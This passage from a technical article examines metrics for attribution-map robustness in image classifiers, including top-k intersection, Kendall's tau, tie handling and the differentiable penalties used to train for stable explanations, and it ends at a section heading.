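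The formula k/d assumes that an unrelated map's top pixels could fall anywhere, but in real maps their positions are more constrained. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) raises this objection for heart ultrasound, where the score is the overlap between a map and the outline of the ventricle. A transformer's map follows its grid of patches and a convolutional network's map follows a coarse feature grid, even when the map carries no information about the particular image. The paper therefore argues for measuring the chance level by putting a random map through the same processing.

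For example, suppose a handwritten digit covers 150 of an image's 784 pixels and both maps place their whole top 100 on the digit. Two random sets of 100 from those 150 pixels would share 67 per cent on average and at least 50 per cent. Real maps could overlap less than this, because a perturbation with a budget of 0.3 can brighten the background and draw some attribution there. Still, 12.8 per cent is probably too low a chance level for digits. Comparing the maps of different images in the same collection might give a better estimate.

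### How the score depends on k

At k = d the score is always 100 per cent, but it does not rise steadily on the way there. Take ten pixels that the original map ranks A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J and the perturbed map ranks B, A, E, F, C, D, G, H, I, J. The same two maps give these scores:

| k | Shared pixels | Top-k intersection | Chance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 0% | 10% |
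| 2 | A, B | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | A, B | 67% | 30% |
| 4 | A, B | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | A, B, C, E | 80% | 50% |
| 6 | A to F | 100% | 60% |

All the changes here are swaps between pixels close together in the ranking. A swap lowers the top-k intersection only when the swapped pixels are on opposite sides of the cut-off. With thousands of pixels the jumps are smaller, but they have the same cause. If many pixels around rank k have almost equal attribution scores, a tiny change to the map moves many of them across the cut-off. A map with a clear gap in scores after its first 1,000 pixels would keep the same top 1,000 under that change.

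Reporting the overlap at several values of k guards against an unlucky choice of cut-off. In a different setting, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the maps of separately trained models that perform about equally well, and gives the overlap for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of positions. Setting k as a percentage also makes the chance level equal to that percentage, whatever the size of the image.

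Kamath and colleagues also varied k, up to 100 on the smaller images and up to 1,000 on flowers. For the ordinarily trained flower model, at every k they plotted, roughly a third or fewer of the top pixels stayed in the top k after the attack, compared with roughly two thirds or more after random noise. The gap between attack and noise on flowers therefore does not depend on one particular choice of k.

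When the attack and the evaluation use different values of k, the chance level depends only on the k in the evaluation. Chen and colleagues' MNIST experiment uses 200 for the attack and 100 for the evaluation, so the chance level is 12.8 per cent rather than 25.5. Success at one k is also weak evidence of success at the other. For example, an attack might push half of the original top 200 pixels out of the new top 200. The top-100 intersection would still be 100 per cent if those were the pixels ranked 101 to 200 and the rest stayed in order, but it would be zero if they were the first 100.

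Wang and Kong give a single k of 100 for MNIST, and their ordinarily trained model kept 32 per cent of its top pixels, compared with 47 per cent in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The mismatch in k may have weakened the earlier attack. But Wang and Kong also used a different network and 200 steps instead of 100, and on Fashion-MNIST their score was higher (43 against 39 per cent) even though their budget was three times as large.

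### What random noise does to the top set

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the effect of noise on ImageNet images by randomly moving every value in the image up or down by the full budget. At a budget of 8, the overlap between the maps' top 1,000 pixels was less than 30 per cent. Unrelated maps would share only about 19 of those pixels, or roughly 2 per cent, so maps with an overlap near 30 per cent still have a great deal in common.

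Kamath and colleagues tested noise on integrated-gradients maps from ordinarily trained models in two ways. In one, each image got its own random pattern. In the other, which they call universal, they drew one pattern and added it to every image. The table gives the average top-k intersection:

| Images | Separate noise for each image | One pattern for all images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.75 | 0.59 |
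| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| GTSRB | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Flower | 0.82 | 0.93 |

They conclude that, by this measure, a single random pattern can appear to be an effective attack on every image. The MNIST result fits that claim, but on traffic signs and flowers the shared pattern was less effective than separate noise for each image.

The large differences between the columns are odd. For any one image, a pattern drawn for it alone and a pattern shared with other images come from the same distribution, so the two averages should agree over many repetitions. The gaps must come from the particular pattern that Kamath and colleagues drew or from some other difference between the runs. For flowers, a pattern over all the colour values contains 49,152 random signs, so one draw should not change the explanations so much less than the rest. The paper's noise scores also vary elsewhere. In a separate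 comparison of explanation methods, integrated gradients scored 0.70 on MNIST and 0.63 on Fashion-MNIST under noise. Differences of a few points between noise scores are therefore weak evidence.

The attribution method makes a larger difference. On a normally trained ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, noise left 38 per cent of the top set in place for the simple gradient, 26 per cent for integrated gradients and 10 per cent for layer-wise relevance propagation, an older relative of DeepLIFT. Ghorbani and colleagues had found integrated gradients the hardest of their three methods to attack, but on this network, at least, it withstood noise less well than the simple gradient.

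### Unstable maps or a strict measure

These results can be read as evidence that the maps are unstable even without an attack. Ghorbani and colleagues warn that the scores of single pixels, or of small groups of pixels, can be sensitive even to random perturbation. This matters to a scientist who wants to know exactly which pixels a model relied on, because a list of the top 1,000 is unreliable if a noisier camera would replace most of it. The test noise is harsh, since it moves every value by the full budget, but networks usually keep their predictions under noise of 8 steps out of 255.

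Kamath and colleagues think the measure is too strict because it counts a top pixel as lost when a neighboring pixel replaces it, even if the highlight as a whole has hardly moved. They show a digit whose maps look alike before and after noise but share only about two thirds of their top 100 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of their ImageNet maps, although small local patches were sensitive.

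Both readings can be true of the same map, since the exact pixels can change while the region they mark stays stable. A doctor who wants to know which part of a scan to examine needs only the region, so a low top-k intersection under noise exaggerates the problem for that use. Top-k intersection cannot distinguish small shifts within a region from a move to a different region, because it ignores how far the new top pixels are from the old ones. Kamath and colleagues therefore propose scores that allow for small shifts.

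### Attack scores beside noise scores

Whichever reading is right, an attack score alone includes damage that noise would have done anyway. Kamath and colleagues measured the damage from both the attack and noise for integrated gradients on ordinarily trained models. The last column of the table below, calculated from their measurements, divides the share of top pixels lost to noise by the share lost to the top-k attack.

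| Images | Chance level | Top-k attack | Mass-centre attack | Random noise | Noise loss as a share of top-k attack loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 13% | 46% | 58% | 74% | 49% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13% | 38% | 56% | 54% | 75% |
| Flower | 6% | 18% | 42% | 82% | 22% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 5% | 9% | 31% | 73% |

The attack displaces most of the top pixels on both flowers and ImageNet, but random noise accounts for much more of the loss on ImageNet. On flowers, noise displaces 18 per cent of the top pixels and the attack displaces 82 per cent, so most of the loss depends on a deliberate search. On ImageNet, noise alone displaces 69 per cent, and the search adds another 26 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, random noise did slightly more damage than the mass-centre attack.

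The comparison is only fair if the noise score uses the same network, attribution method, budget and k as the attack score. The comparison also matters when evaluating defences. Kamath and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST model scored 54 per cent under the top-k attack, compared with 46 for the ordinary model, but 69 per cent under random noise, compared with 74. By this measure, training made the maps slightly less stable under random noise, which someone who saw only the attack scores would miss.

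## Kendall's tau as a score for two attribution maps

Top-k intersection ignores the order of the pixels within the top set and any changes below the cut-off. Papers therefore usually also report a rank correlation, which compares the order of all the pixels in the two maps. Most papers since 2019 that use the top-k attack report Kendall's tau.

### Counting pairs of pixels

Take any two pixels. The pair is concordant if both maps give the higher score to the same pixel, and discordant if one map favours the first pixel and the other map the second. An image with d pixels has d(d − 1)/2 pairs, which comes to 306,936 for an MNIST digit. If C of them are concordant and D are discordant, then

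$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 when both maps rank all the pixels in the same order and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. If neither map has tied scores, the share of pixel pairs that both maps rank in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0.2 therefore means that the maps agree on the order of 60 per cent of the pairs.

For two unrelated maps, half the pairs agree on average, so the chance level of tau is 0 whatever the size of the image. This is an advantage over top-k intersection, whose chance level depends on k and d. If one of the rankings is random, the standard deviation of tau around zero is

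$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2d+5)}{9d(d-1)}}$$

which is 0.024 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 0.005 for the 16,384 pixels of a flower photograph. Unrelated attribution maps probably vary more than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar scores.

Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. If pixel i has rank rᵢ in one map and r′ᵢ in the other, and there are no ties, this simplifies to

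$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - r'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Suppose five pixels A to E have ranks 1 to 5 in the original map and ranks 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 after a perturbation. Three of the ten pairs have changed order (A and B, A and C, B and C), so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. A and C have each moved two places, so the squared differences add up to 8 and rho is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The top two pixels were A and B and are now C and B, an overlap of 50 per cent. The table adds two other perturbations of the same map:

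| New ranks of A, B, C, D, E | Discordant pairs | Tau | Rho | Top-2 intersection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

Rho squares the number of places each pixel moves, so A's fall from first to fourth in the middle row lowers rho more than several shorter moves do. Tau counts only the pairs that have changed order. The middle row therefore has a higher tau but a lower rho than the bottom row.

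### The switch from rho to tau

The original attack paper, by Ghorbani and colleagues, used Spearman's rho. Wang and Kong (2022) wrote that all earlier studies of attributional robustness, including this one, used Kendall's tau, and their 2024 paper, *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, again cites it for Kendall's measure. The correlations in the original paper are not directly comparable with later tau values, since the same two maps can have a rho of 0.6 and a tau of 0.4.

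Chen and colleagues switched from rho to tau in 2019. They report that on images of traffic signs and flowers, rho was often too high to fit what they saw in the maps. Tau was consistently lower and, in their view, fit better. Their results tables include only tau, so readers can't check the comparison.

That tau is lower is mostly a matter of arithmetic. If the scores in two maps follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then

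$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r, \qquad \rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}$$

For r = 0.5, tau is 0.33 and rho is 0.48. When the correlation is weak, rho is about one and a half times tau.

Kamath and colleagues report both measures for their random-noise tests of integrated gradients, with either separate noise for each image or one shared pattern:

| Images | Rho, separate noise | Tau, separate noise | Rho, one pattern | Tau, one pattern |
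| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.535 | 0.434 | 0.483 | 0.406 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.679 | 0.515 | 0.715 | 0.569 |
| GTSRB | 0.943 | 0.814 | 0.989 | 0.924 |
| Flower | 0.956 | 0.834 | 0.991 | 0.932 |

Tau is lower than rho in all eight cases, but both measures rank the cases in the same order, while top-k intersection ranks them differently. On flowers with separate noise, the formulas for a bivariate normal distribution predict a rho of 0.963 from the tau of 0.834, close to the measured 0.956. The fit is worse for MNIST, where they predict 0.61 and the measured rho is 0.535.

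Lower scores do not make a measure more sensitive, since subtracting 0.1 from every rho would also lower the scores. Tau also varies less by chance. For 784 pixels, the standard deviation is 0.036 for rho and 0.024 for tau, again a ratio of 1.5. To show that tau matches visual inspection better, an experiment would need pairs of maps that the two measures put in opposite orders, like the last two rows of the five-pixel table, and would have to find that viewers agree with tau. Chen and colleagues report no such test.

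Tau is easier to interpret than rho when two maps are very similar. A rho of 0.956 looks like almost no change, whereas a tau of 0.834 means that one pair of pixels in twelve changed order. But neither measure accounts for where pixels are in the image, which greatly affects how a map looks.

### How tau and top-k intersection come apart

Take a map of 10,000 pixels and let k be 100. Suppose a perturbation swaps the first hundred pixels in the ranking with the second hundred and leaves everything else in order. None of the original top 100 is still in the top 100, so the top-k intersection is 0. The only discordant pairs consist of one pixel from each group, which makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs out of 49,995,000. Tau is

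$$1 - \frac{2 \times 10{,}000}{49{,}995{,}000} = 0.9996$$

Suppose that a different perturbation keeps the top hundred in order and reverses the order of the other 9,900. The top-k intersection is 100 per cent, but 49,000,050 pairs are discordant and tau is −0.96.

In both cases tau depends almost entirely on pixels outside the top set, because it gives every pair the same weight and about 98 per cent of the pairs contain no top-100 pixel. The order of the 8,000th and 9,000th pixels counts as much as the order of the first and the 9,000th, though a viewer of the heatmap would probably see the 8,000th and 9,000th as equally dark and the first as bright. If an attack sent the top hundred pixels to the bottom of the ranking and the other pixels kept their order, tau would still be 0.96.

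The imbalance is smaller in the published experiments, where the top set is a larger part of the image, but it is still considerable. With k = 1,000 on flower photographs, 88 per cent of pairs contain no top pixel, and only 0.4 per cent contain two. With k = 100 on MNIST, 76 per cent of pairs contain no top pixel.

This can matter a lot for a single picture. The windflower kept only one of its top 1,000 pixels, but Chen and colleagues report a tau of 0.26, which means about 63 per cent of all pixel pairs were still in the same order. By the formula for random rankings, that tau is about fifty standard deviations above zero. The attack replaced almost all of the top 1,000 pixels but left much of the remaining order in place.

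The choice of measure can also change how well a defence appears to work. In 2022, Wang and Kong compared twelve defended models on CIFAR-10. One of them, trained with a method called ART, had the lowest top-k intersection (70 per cent) but the fourth-highest tau (0.69). On Fashion-MNIST, the ART model's maps were more fragile than the undefended model's by top-k intersection (32 per cent against 43) but slightly less fragile by tau (0.21 against 0.19).

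In their 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10, Wang and Kong averaged integrated-gradients maps over many randomly perturbed copies of the image. For an ordinarily trained model under attack, this raised the top-k intersection only from 47 to 53 per cent, but it raised tau from 0.17 to 0.38. Averaging may have mainly steadied the scores of the many unimportant pixels.

### The results of Chen and colleagues

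Chen and colleagues' experiments show the same disagreement between whole image datasets. Each entry below gives the average top-k intersection of integrated-gradients maps under the top-k attack, followed by the average tau. Chen and colleagues designed two of the training methods, IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM, to keep these maps steady.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
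| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 47% / 0.18 | 63% / 0.24 | 71% / 0.28 | 72% / 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39% / 0.46 | 46% / 0.63 | 59% / 0.62 | 72% / 0.67 |
| GTSRB | 54% / 0.68 | 69% / 0.75 | 75% / 0.76 | 74% / 0.77 |
| Flower | 8% / 0.50 | 56% / 0.78 | 65% / 0.76 | 66% / 0.80 |

Within each row, the two measures mostly agree. All three special kinds of training improve on ordinary training by both measures, and IG-SUM-NORM has the highest tau on all four collections. But IG-NORM is consistently better than adversarial training only by top-k intersection. Its tau is slightly lower on both Fashion-MNIST (0.617 against 0.625) and flowers (0.759 against 0.778), although Chen and colleagues write that their models' attributions are consistently more robust than those of adversarially trained models.

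Comparisons between rows are harder to interpret. With ordinary training, the flower maps keep 8 per cent of their top pixels, close to the 6 per cent expected by chance, while 75 per cent of all pixel pairs stay in order. The MNIST maps keep 47 per cent of their top pixels, but only 59 per cent of pairs stay in order. Flowers are therefore the most fragile of the four collections by top-k intersection, while MNIST is the most fragile by tau.

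IG-NORM has a higher overlap on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST (71 against 59 per cent) but less than half the tau (0.28 against 0.62). IG-SUM-NORM keeps 72 per cent of the top pixels on both, but its tau is 0.31 on MNIST and 0.67 on Fashion-MNIST. The chance level can't explain these differences, because both datasets have 784-pixel images and k is 100 for both. The attack's budget was three times as large on MNIST, which may have disturbed the order of the unimportant pixels more. Another likely reason is that MNIST images are mostly black.

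### Ties and black backgrounds

The formula for tau needs a rule for pairs of pixels with equal scores. The simplest version, tau-a, counts a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant but still includes it in the total. Another version, tau-b, adjusts the total. With n₀ for the number of all pairs, n₁ for the pairs tied in one map and n₂ for the pairs tied in the other,

$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{n_0}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}$$

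If a map with the scores 5, 3, 0, 0, 0 is compared with itself, seven of the ten pairs of pixels are concordant and three are tied, so tau-a is 0.7 and tau-b is 1. If a perturbation then changes the scores to 5, 3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, no pair reverses its order, but the three tied pixels now have different scores. Tau-a between the original and perturbed maps is still 0.7, but tau-b falls to 7/√70 ≈ 0.84.

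With integrated gradients and a black baseline, every black pixel in an image scores zero, so these pixels are all tied. If a digit covers 150 of the 784 pixels, which is typical for MNIST, the other 634 form 200,661 tied pairs, or 65 per cent of all pairs. Tau-a then cannot exceed 0.35, even between a map and itself. Tau-b can reach 1 for identical maps, but if the attack brightens the background and gives every black pixel its own small score, the highest possible tau-b is 0.59. For a piece of clothing that covers half the image, the limits are 0.75 for tau-a and 0.87 for tau-b.

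These limits could account for much of the gap between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. IG-NORM's tau is 0.28 on MNIST and 0.62 on Fashion-MNIST, each 82 per cent of that dataset's limit for tau-a. If Chen and colleagues computed tau-a with a black baseline, the difference may therefore come entirely from the backgrounds. If they computed tau-b, the scores are 48 and 71 per cent of their limits, and part of the difference remains.

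Chen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for the simple gradient, which does not multiply by the pixel's distance from a baseline, so a black pixel usually has a nonzero score and the background isn't tied. IG-SUM-NORM had an overlap of 62 per cent and a tau of 0.29 on MNIST, and 55 per cent and 0.37 on Fashion-MNIST. The gap in tau between the two datasets shrank from 0.36 to 0.08. On the ordinarily trained MNIST model, where the simple gradient also leaves few ties, the attack brought both measures close to chance. The overlap was 17 per cent, compared with 13 for unrelated maps, and tau was 0.01.

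It is not obvious which version of tau the published scores use. Chen and colleagues describe the measure in words and cite Kendall, without a formula. The 2022 paper by Wang and Kong prints

$$\tau = \frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(x_i - x_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(x'_i - x'_j)$$

where x and x′ are the two maps. The sign of zero is zero, so this is tau-a. Yet their best average on MNIST is 0.45, with a black baseline, and tau-a could only reach that if the digits covered at least 205 pixels on average. Their program therefore probably dealt with ties in some other way. The function for Kendall's tau in SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes tau-b unless the user asks for something else, and a tau-b of 0.45 would be possible.

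The 2024 paper by Wang and Kong gives a different formula under the same name. Here g(x) is the original map, g(x̃) is the perturbed one, and # stands for the number of pairs (i, j) that meet all the conditions in the braces:

$$\frac{2}{d(d-1)}\;\#\{(i,j) : i<j,\;\; g(x)_i > g(x)_j,\;\; g(\tilde x)_i > g(\tilde x)_j\}$$

The formula's result depends on how the pixels are numbered, which should not affect a measure of similarity. The formula counts a pair of pixels only if the one with the lower number has the higher score in both maps. For two identical maps with the scores 3, 2, 1, the formula therefore gives 1. Numbering the same pixels in reverse changes the order of the scores to 1, 2, 3 in both maps, and the result is 0.

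The formula is probably a slip in the write-up rather than in the program. For an ordinary photograph, the feature numbered first has the higher score in about half the pairs, so the formula would give even identical maps only about 0.5. But the paper reports averages of up to 0.78 on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the program computed a normal tau. The paper's verbal description, "the proportion of pairs of features that have the same order", matches neither the formula nor a normal tau. That proportion is (1 + τ)/2. Taken literally, the description would mean that the ordinary model's score of 0.15 for the simple gradient showed only 15 per cent of the pairs agreeing, far fewer than for two unrelated maps. If the score is a normal tau, about 57 per cent agreed.

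### Tau under random noise

An attack's tau score, like its top-k intersection, should be compared with the score under noise. Kamath and colleagues used the same networks and attack settings as Chen and colleagues on the four smaller collections, so one paper's noise results can reasonably be compared with the other's attack results. Both tau columns are for integrated gradients on ordinarily trained models, with separate noise for each image. The last two columns give the loss under noise divided by the loss under the top-k attack, calculated from the published scores.

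| Images | Tau under noise | Tau under attack | Noise loss as a share of attack loss, by tau | The same, by top-k intersection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.43 | 0.18 | 69% | 47% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.52 | 0.46 | 90% | 76% |
| GTSRB | 0.81 | 0.68 | 58% | 39% |
| Flower | 0.83 | 0.50 | 33% | 20% |

Measured by tau, noise accounts for a larger share of the damage on every collection. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack lowers tau to 0.46, but noise alone lowers it to 0.52. Ties exaggerate the effect on the two collections with black backgrounds, because they keep tau below 1 even when the image is unchanged. But ties are unlikely to matter much for the photographs of traffic signs and flowers, which show the same pattern.

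This may be because noise shuffles pixels throughout the ranking, including the many with small and similar scores, while the attack's objective only concerns the top k. Tau gives most of its weight to the pairs that noise disturbs most easily, so it is a poor choice for measuring how much a deliberate attack on the top pixels adds to ordinary noise. It is better suited to tasks such as checking whether the whole ranking is stable enough for a later analysis that uses all of it.

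### Giving the top of the ranking more weight

The problem of comparing rankings whose first few places matter most is older than attribution attacks. It comes up with search engines, for instance, where few people look past the first page of results. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) adapts Kendall's count of discordant pairs to two lists that each contain only the top k items, which may differ between the lists. If both items in a pair are in both lists, the usual rule applies. An item missing from a list must rank below everything on it, which often settles whether the pair is discordant. The only undecided pairs are those where one list contains both items and the other contains neither. For these, the user sets a penalty between 0 and 1.

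With that penalty at 0, the largest possible count is k², which occurs when the two lists have nothing in common. Dividing by k² gives a distance from 0 to 1. In the example with 10,000 pixels, this distance is 1 if the first and second hundred trade places and 0 if everything below the top hundred is reversed, so it agrees with top-k intersection in both cases. Unlike top-k intersection, it also depends on the order within the top set. If the top hundred pixels are reversed among themselves, the distance is about 0.5, while the top-k intersection is still 100 per cent.

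A weighted tau keeps all the pixels and gives more weight to pairs near the top. One simple choice is to weight the pair of pixels ranked i and j in the original map by 1/i + 1/j, and another is to use 1/(i × j), which concentrates the weight much more strongly. The table compares them with the other measures on the two constructed cases:

| Measure | First and second hundred swapped | Top hundred kept, rest reversed |
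| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-100 intersection | 0% | 100% |
| Spearman's rho | 0.99999 | −0.94 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.9996 | −0.96 |
| Weighted tau, weight 1/i + 1/j | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Weighted tau, weight 1/(i × j) | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Top-100 list distance (0 = same list) | 1 | 0 |

Weighting brings the two scores closer together, but even with the steeper weights, the map that lost its entire top hundred scores higher. Those pixels fell only a hundred places out of 10,000, which still counts as a small change in a weighted tau. Users also have to choose the weights, and the results can depend on that choice as much as top-k intersection depends on k.

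Kamath and colleagues cite Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar for a related measure that does not depend on a single k. The measure sums the mismatch between the two top-k sets over every k, with weights that shrink as k grows. A pixel that drops from first place to last therefore adds to the mismatch at almost every k, while one that drops from 900th place adds to it only at k of 900 or more, where the weights are smaller. Kamath and colleagues use this sum in a proof, as an upper bound on a distance of their own, but their experiments report overlaps at particular values of k, along with rho and tau.

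All the measures in the table use only the order of the scores, so they give the same result whether or not a change in order is easy to see. For example, a viewer could hardly notice the first and second hundred pixels trading places if all 200 had nearly equal scores, but the same swap would move the whole highlight if the first hundred were ten times as bright as the second.

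## Differentiable substitutes for rank agreement, and training with them

Tau and top-k intersection depend only on the order of the pixels, so they stay constant under most tiny changes to a network's weights and jump when two pixels swap ranks. Neither measure therefore has a useful gradient, which training needs to adjust the weights. A researcher who wants to train a network with steadier maps has to optimise something else, just as the attacker had to replace the overlap count.

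One option is to replace each jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2024), whose first author is not the Chen of the 2019 paper, considered this for a measure of their own. They warn that such curves flatten out, so that the gradient can vanish. A CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values would also have 4.7 million pairs to smooth. Most defences instead add a simpler penalty to the training loss:

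$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,\tilde x,y) + \lambda\, d\big(g(x),\, g(\tilde x)\big)\Big]$$

Here g(x) is the map for the image x, x̃ is a perturbed copy of x, λ is the penalty's weight, and d is the substitute for rank agreement.

The choice of d matters most when scores are close together. Take the four-pixel map (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) and two perturbed versions of it:

| | Map A | Map B |
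| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 0.34, 0.28, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Kendall's tau with the original | 1 | −1 |
| Top-2 intersection | 100% | 0% |
| l1 distance (sum of absolute differences) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | −1 |
| Average of the original top two minus average of the rest | 0.12 | −0.04 |

Map A keeps the original order and map B reverses it. The l1 distance is the same for both maps and the cosine is nearly the same, but the Pearson correlation and the margin in the last row differ clearly. Researchers have built a training method on each of these four quantities.

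### The l1 norm: IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM

Chen and colleagues designed the earliest of the four. Wang and Kong describe it as a penalty on the l1 distance between two maps, but the original formula is slightly different. It computes integrated gradients for the training loss instead of the class score, and it uses the original image as the baseline and the perturbed image as the end point. IG-NORM is

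$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|\tilde x - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i \big|\mathrm{IG}^{L}_i(x \to \tilde x)\big|\Big]$$

Each term in the sum is the amount that one pixel's change contributed to the change in the loss.

This form is closely related to adversarial training. By completeness, the attributions add up to L(x̃) − L(x). If the penalty used their plain sum, with λ set to 1, the objective would become L(x) + max[L(x̃) − L(x)]. This is the largest loss within the budget, which is what adversarial training minimizes. Adversarial training therefore controls only the total of the attributions. If one pixel's change adds 5 to the loss and another's subtracts 5, the total is 0 and adversarial training doesn't penalize them, whereas the sum of absolute values is 10.

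For a one-layer network, adversarial training and training with a direct penalty on attribution changes have the same objective. The worst perturbation moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so all the attributions are positive and none cancel out. In a deep network, a pixel's effect depends on the other pixels, so attributions can cancel. There is therefore reason to expect that adversarial training makes attribution maps somewhat more stable, and that a direct penalty could stabilize them further.

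IG-SUM-NORM combines the two objectives by searching for the image that maximises L(x̃) + β Σ|IGᵢ|. Its predictions are also more robust to attack than IG-NORM's. When Chen and colleagues altered flower photographs to change their predicted labels, the IG-NORM model classified 24 per cent correctly, the adversarially trained model 42 per cent and the IG-SUM-NORM model 47 per cent.

Training alternates between searching for a perturbed image that makes the penalty large and updating the weights with that image held fixed. Both steps need second derivatives because the penalty already contains gradients, which the search differentiates with respect to the pixels and the update differentiates with respect to the weights.

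Chen and colleagues report that the optimisation did not work very well. When training stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was about 1, but the IG-NORM penalty was still between 10 and 20. They suspect numerical problems with the second derivatives, or network designs unsuited to steady attributions, and they found that deeper networks made training very unstable. A better optimiser might therefore achieve more with the same objective than these models' scores suggest.

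The objective also ignores order. Wang and Kong illustrate the same problem for distances between maps, using three perturbed versions of one picture. Their maps are all at an l1 distance of 0.7 from the original picture's map, but have very different values of tau.

### Pearson correlation: AdvAAT

AdvAAT, a method by Ivankay and colleagues from 2020, replaces the norm with the Pearson correlation r between the two maps. As Wang and Kong write it, the program looks for the perturbed image that maximises

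$$L(\theta,\tilde x,y) + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{r\big(\mathrm{IG}(x),\, \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x)\big) + 1}{2}\right)$$

and trains on that image. The part in brackets runs from 0 for perfectly correlated maps to 1 for perfectly opposed ones. Pearson's correlation is also what Spearman's rho computes after replacing scores with ranks, so it is a natural differentiable stand-in for a rank correlation.

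Wang and Kong object that Pearson's correlation is unstable when a map's scores are all nearly equal. The formula subtracts the average from every score, which leaves almost nothing in a nearly flat map, so a tiny perturbation η determines the result. They show that adding η and subtracting η then give correlations of opposite sign. In their simulation comparing a fixed vector of 10,000 entries with 1,000 random vectors, Kendall's tau followed cosine similarity more closely than it followed Pearson's correlation.

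Tau is also unstable when all the scores in a map are nearly equal, because a tiny perturbation can reverse their order. This happens in map B, where Pearson's correlation is low because the ranking has changed. The cosine stays steady because it does not reflect this change. That steadiness is not obviously an advantage for a researcher who wants to raise tau, though it may be for one who wants a smooth training signal.

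### The cosine theorem and its limits

Cosine similarity treats each map as a vector and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Like the rank measures, it doesn't change if every score in a map doubles. Wang and Kong prove a theorem that links it to tau. Let Y be the original map, and X and X′ two perturbed maps. The theorem makes these assumptions:

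- The entries of Y are random and positive, and the entries of X and X′ are zero or positive.
- A chain of maps leads from X to X′, and each step either swaps two entries or multiplies one entry by a factor of at most 1.
- No step raises the cosine with Y.

Under these conditions

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau(X,Y)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\tau(X',Y)]$$

where the average runs over the random maps Y that satisfy the third condition. Informally, the perturbed map with the higher cosine also has the higher tau on average.

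In the proof, swapping entries p and q lowers the cosine only if X and Y had ranked those two pixels in the same order. The swap makes that pair discordant and cannot produce a net gain in agreement among the pairs that involve other pixels, so a swap that lowers the cosine lowers tau for every Y. When shrinking an entry pushes its pixel just below the next one in the ranking, the cosine condition implies that Y ranked the shrunken pixel higher with probability at least one half. Tau therefore falls or stays the same on average, but it may rise in a particular case.

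This step also assumes that, beforehand, either of two entries in Y is equally likely to be the larger one. But in a real attribution map, a pixel on the object is usually more likely to score highly than one in the corner.

Wang and Kong assume that the chain exists. In a numerical search, they found one at least 80 per cent of the time for vectors with up to ten entries. They argue, plausibly, that higher dimensions offer many more possible chains, but they did not run the search on vectors as large as an image.

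The theorem compares two maps on average and sets no minimum for tau at a given cosine. The gap can be enormous. Take a map with 101 pixels in which one pixel scores 100 and the other hundred score 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. A perturbation leaves the bright pixel alone and reverses the order of all the others. The cosine is

$$\frac{100^2 + 17.17}{100^2 + 33.84} = 0.998$$

Of the 5,050 pairs, only the 100 that include the bright pixel keep their order, so tau is (100 − 4,950)/5,050 = −0.96. The top-10 intersection is 10 per cent.

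Suppose another perturbation only dims the bright pixel from 100 to 20. Every pixel keeps its rank, so tau is 1, but the cosine drops to 0.975. A penalty of 1 − cosine would be about fifteen times larger for this map than for the one with the reversed order. The theorem doesn't cover this comparison. Restoring the order would take swaps that raise the cosine, so no permitted chain leads from the reversed map to the dimmed one.

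The cosine weights each pixel by the product of its scores in the two maps, so a few bright pixels can determine the result, whereas the many faint ones determine tau. A viewer of the heatmap would probably not notice that the faint pixels had been reversed, so the cosine may be the better measure for that viewer. But the example shows that training for a high cosine need not produce a high tau.

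### IGR: the cosine as a training penalty

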